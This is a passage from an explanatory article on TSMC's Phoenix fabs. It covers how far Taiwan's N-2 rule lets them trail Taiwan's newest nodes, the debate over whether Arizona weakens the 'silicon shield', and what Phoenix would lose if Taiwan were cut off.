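| Phoenix fab | Newest node in Taiwan at the time | Generations behind, with A16 in the N2 family | With A16 counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab, N4, late 2024 | N3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second fab, N3, 2027 | A16 | 1 | 2 |
| Third fab, N2, by the end of the decade | A14 | 1 | 2 |
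| Fifth fab, probably A14, around 2030 or 2031 | A14 family, possibly its successor | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

If officials count only full generations in volume production, none of these fabs is two generations behind. The second and third fabs would meet the N-2 rule if officials counted A16 as a separate generation. They would also meet it if officials defined N as the newest technology in development, since TSMC will have A14 in risk production in 2027.

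A14 in Phoenix is the hardest case. TSMC has started a full new generation about every three years, with N3 in late 2022 and N2 in late 2025, and A14 is due in 2028. At that pace, A14's successor would arrive around 2031 and the one after it around 2034. An N-1 rule would therefore allow A14 in Phoenix from about 2031, close to when the fifth fab might open, while a strict N-2 rule would delay it until about 2034.

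TSMC can announce A14 for Phoenix without breaking the rule because it has given no date. Taiwan could also count A13 or A12, the variants due in 2029, as a new generation if it wanted to let A14 go to Phoenix earlier. This flexibility lets the government adjust to American pressure, but it also means the rule doesn't guarantee that Taiwan will keep a two-generation lead.

Research is a more lasting advantage for Taiwan. TSMC calls the island its core base for research as well as production, 三立新聞網 reported in July. The company develops new manufacturing processes in Hsinchu, where it opened a research centre for more than 7,000 staff in 2023, and it usually starts volume production of each one at a fab near the engineers who designed it. The research centre planned for Arizona is expected mainly to improve processes that the Phoenix fabs already run. Even a complete Phoenix site would therefore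 get each new generation only after it had been developed in Taiwan.

### Does Arizona weaken the "silicon shield"?

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2000. He argued that the world's need for Taiwanese chips helps protect Taiwan from a Chinese attack. That need could deter China because stopping the supply would damage its own economy, and because the United States would have a strong reason to defend the island. President Tsai Ing-wen used the term in 2021 when she described what Taiwan's chip industry meant for its security.

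Critics of the Arizona plan worry mostly that the United States will have less reason to risk a war over Taiwan if it can get its most important chips at home. In March 2025, after TSMC raised its pledge to $165 billion, Taiwan's former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling TSMC to Trump as a protection fee. Some American politicians have explicitly tied Taiwan's defense to its chips. Vivek Ramaswamy, who ran for the Republican presidential nomination in 2023, said the United States should commit to defending Taiwan only until it no longer needed the island's chips.

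President Lai Ching-te answered Ma's criticism at a press conference with Wei that month. Lai said Washington had not pressured Taiwan over the investment and that TSMC's expansion abroad would strengthen the island's ties with its partners. Wei said demand from American customers had prompted the plan and that the expansion would not slow construction in Taiwan. TSMC has kept that promise so far, as the number of its plants there rose from 11 in 2025 to 13 in 2026.

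Lutnick has made the opposite argument, that some American production makes it easier for the United States to defend Taiwan. In September 2025 he asked how the United States could get the chips it needs to protect Taiwan if Taiwan makes 95% of them. A country that can't build weapons or run data centres without Taiwanese chips might hesitate to enter a war that would cut off the supply.

The shield may also never have been as strong as its supporters believe. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and China's leaders might accept an enormous economic loss to enforce it. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, and much of that would come from lost trade and financial panic, which American fabs can't prevent. Export controls have also reduced China's own stake in Taiwan's chip industry, because China can no longer freely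 buy the most advanced AI chips made there.

The critics are probably right that the plan will weaken the US interest in preventing an attack on Taiwan, but this will probably happen later than they expect. Until at least 2030, the United States would lose nearly all of its newest chips if production in Taiwan stopped, so that interest should hardly change. By the time the full plan is running, perhaps in the late 2030s, the loss would be smaller but still severe. The more immediate danger for Taiwan is that American leaders could come to believe the Phoenix plants have ended US dependence on the island, as claims of a 50% market share suggest, and become less willing to protect it long before that dependence ends.

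### If Taiwan were cut off

A blockade could stop Taiwan's fabs without damaging them. Much of the island's electricity comes from imported natural gas, and its storage tanks hold less than two weeks' supply. The fabs in Phoenix would still have power and water, so their machines would keep running, at least at first.

TSMC has not published an estimate of how long the site could operate alone. What is known about its inputs suggests that some problems would appear at once and others only after years:

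| What Phoenix gets from Taiwan | When its loss would probably matter |
|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging for AI processors | Immediately, until the Arizona packaging plants open |
| Remote help from experienced engineers | Within weeks, whenever a difficult fault appeared |
| Some chemicals and spare parts | Within weeks or months, as stocks ran out |
| Photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern | When a customer had a new design or a mask wore out |
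| New process nodes | After several years |

If a war cut off supplies from Taiwan, chips that don't need packaging there would be least affected. Blackwell wafers would be nearly useless until a packaging plant opened in Arizona, in 2028 at the earliest. Even then, the site would depend on imported memory and substrates, and the war could also disrupt shipping from Japan and South Korea.

The Taiwanese engineers in Phoenix live there and could keep working if Taiwan were cut off, but they would lose the help of colleagues in Taiwan who run the same process on a much larger scale and have usually seen a fault before. A fab can run a mature process without that help, with lower yields when something goes wrong. Starting up a new fab without it would be much harder. If the cut-off came in 2028, for example, TSMC would struggle to open the third fab, because almost everyone who had run N2 in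 volume would be in Taiwan.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader couldn't operate the company's Taiwanese fabs because they need a constant connection with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. Phoenix is closer to many of those suppliers, so it has a better chance of running without Taiwan than a Taiwanese fab would have of running under occupation. Wei calls the planned site an "independent GIGAFAB cluster", but TSMC uses "gigafab" for a site that can process more than 100,000 wafers a month, so the phrase describes the site's scale and doesn't mean it could operate without Taiwan.

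The US government could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make the fabs serve military customers first. Defence needs take few wafers, so even the first two fabs might then be enough to meet them. Commercial customers would face a severe shortage. Even if Arizona had reached its planned 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and beyond, TSMC would lose the other 70%. Intel and Samsung could fill only part of the gap, and Wei estimates that moving a design to either of them takes about five years.
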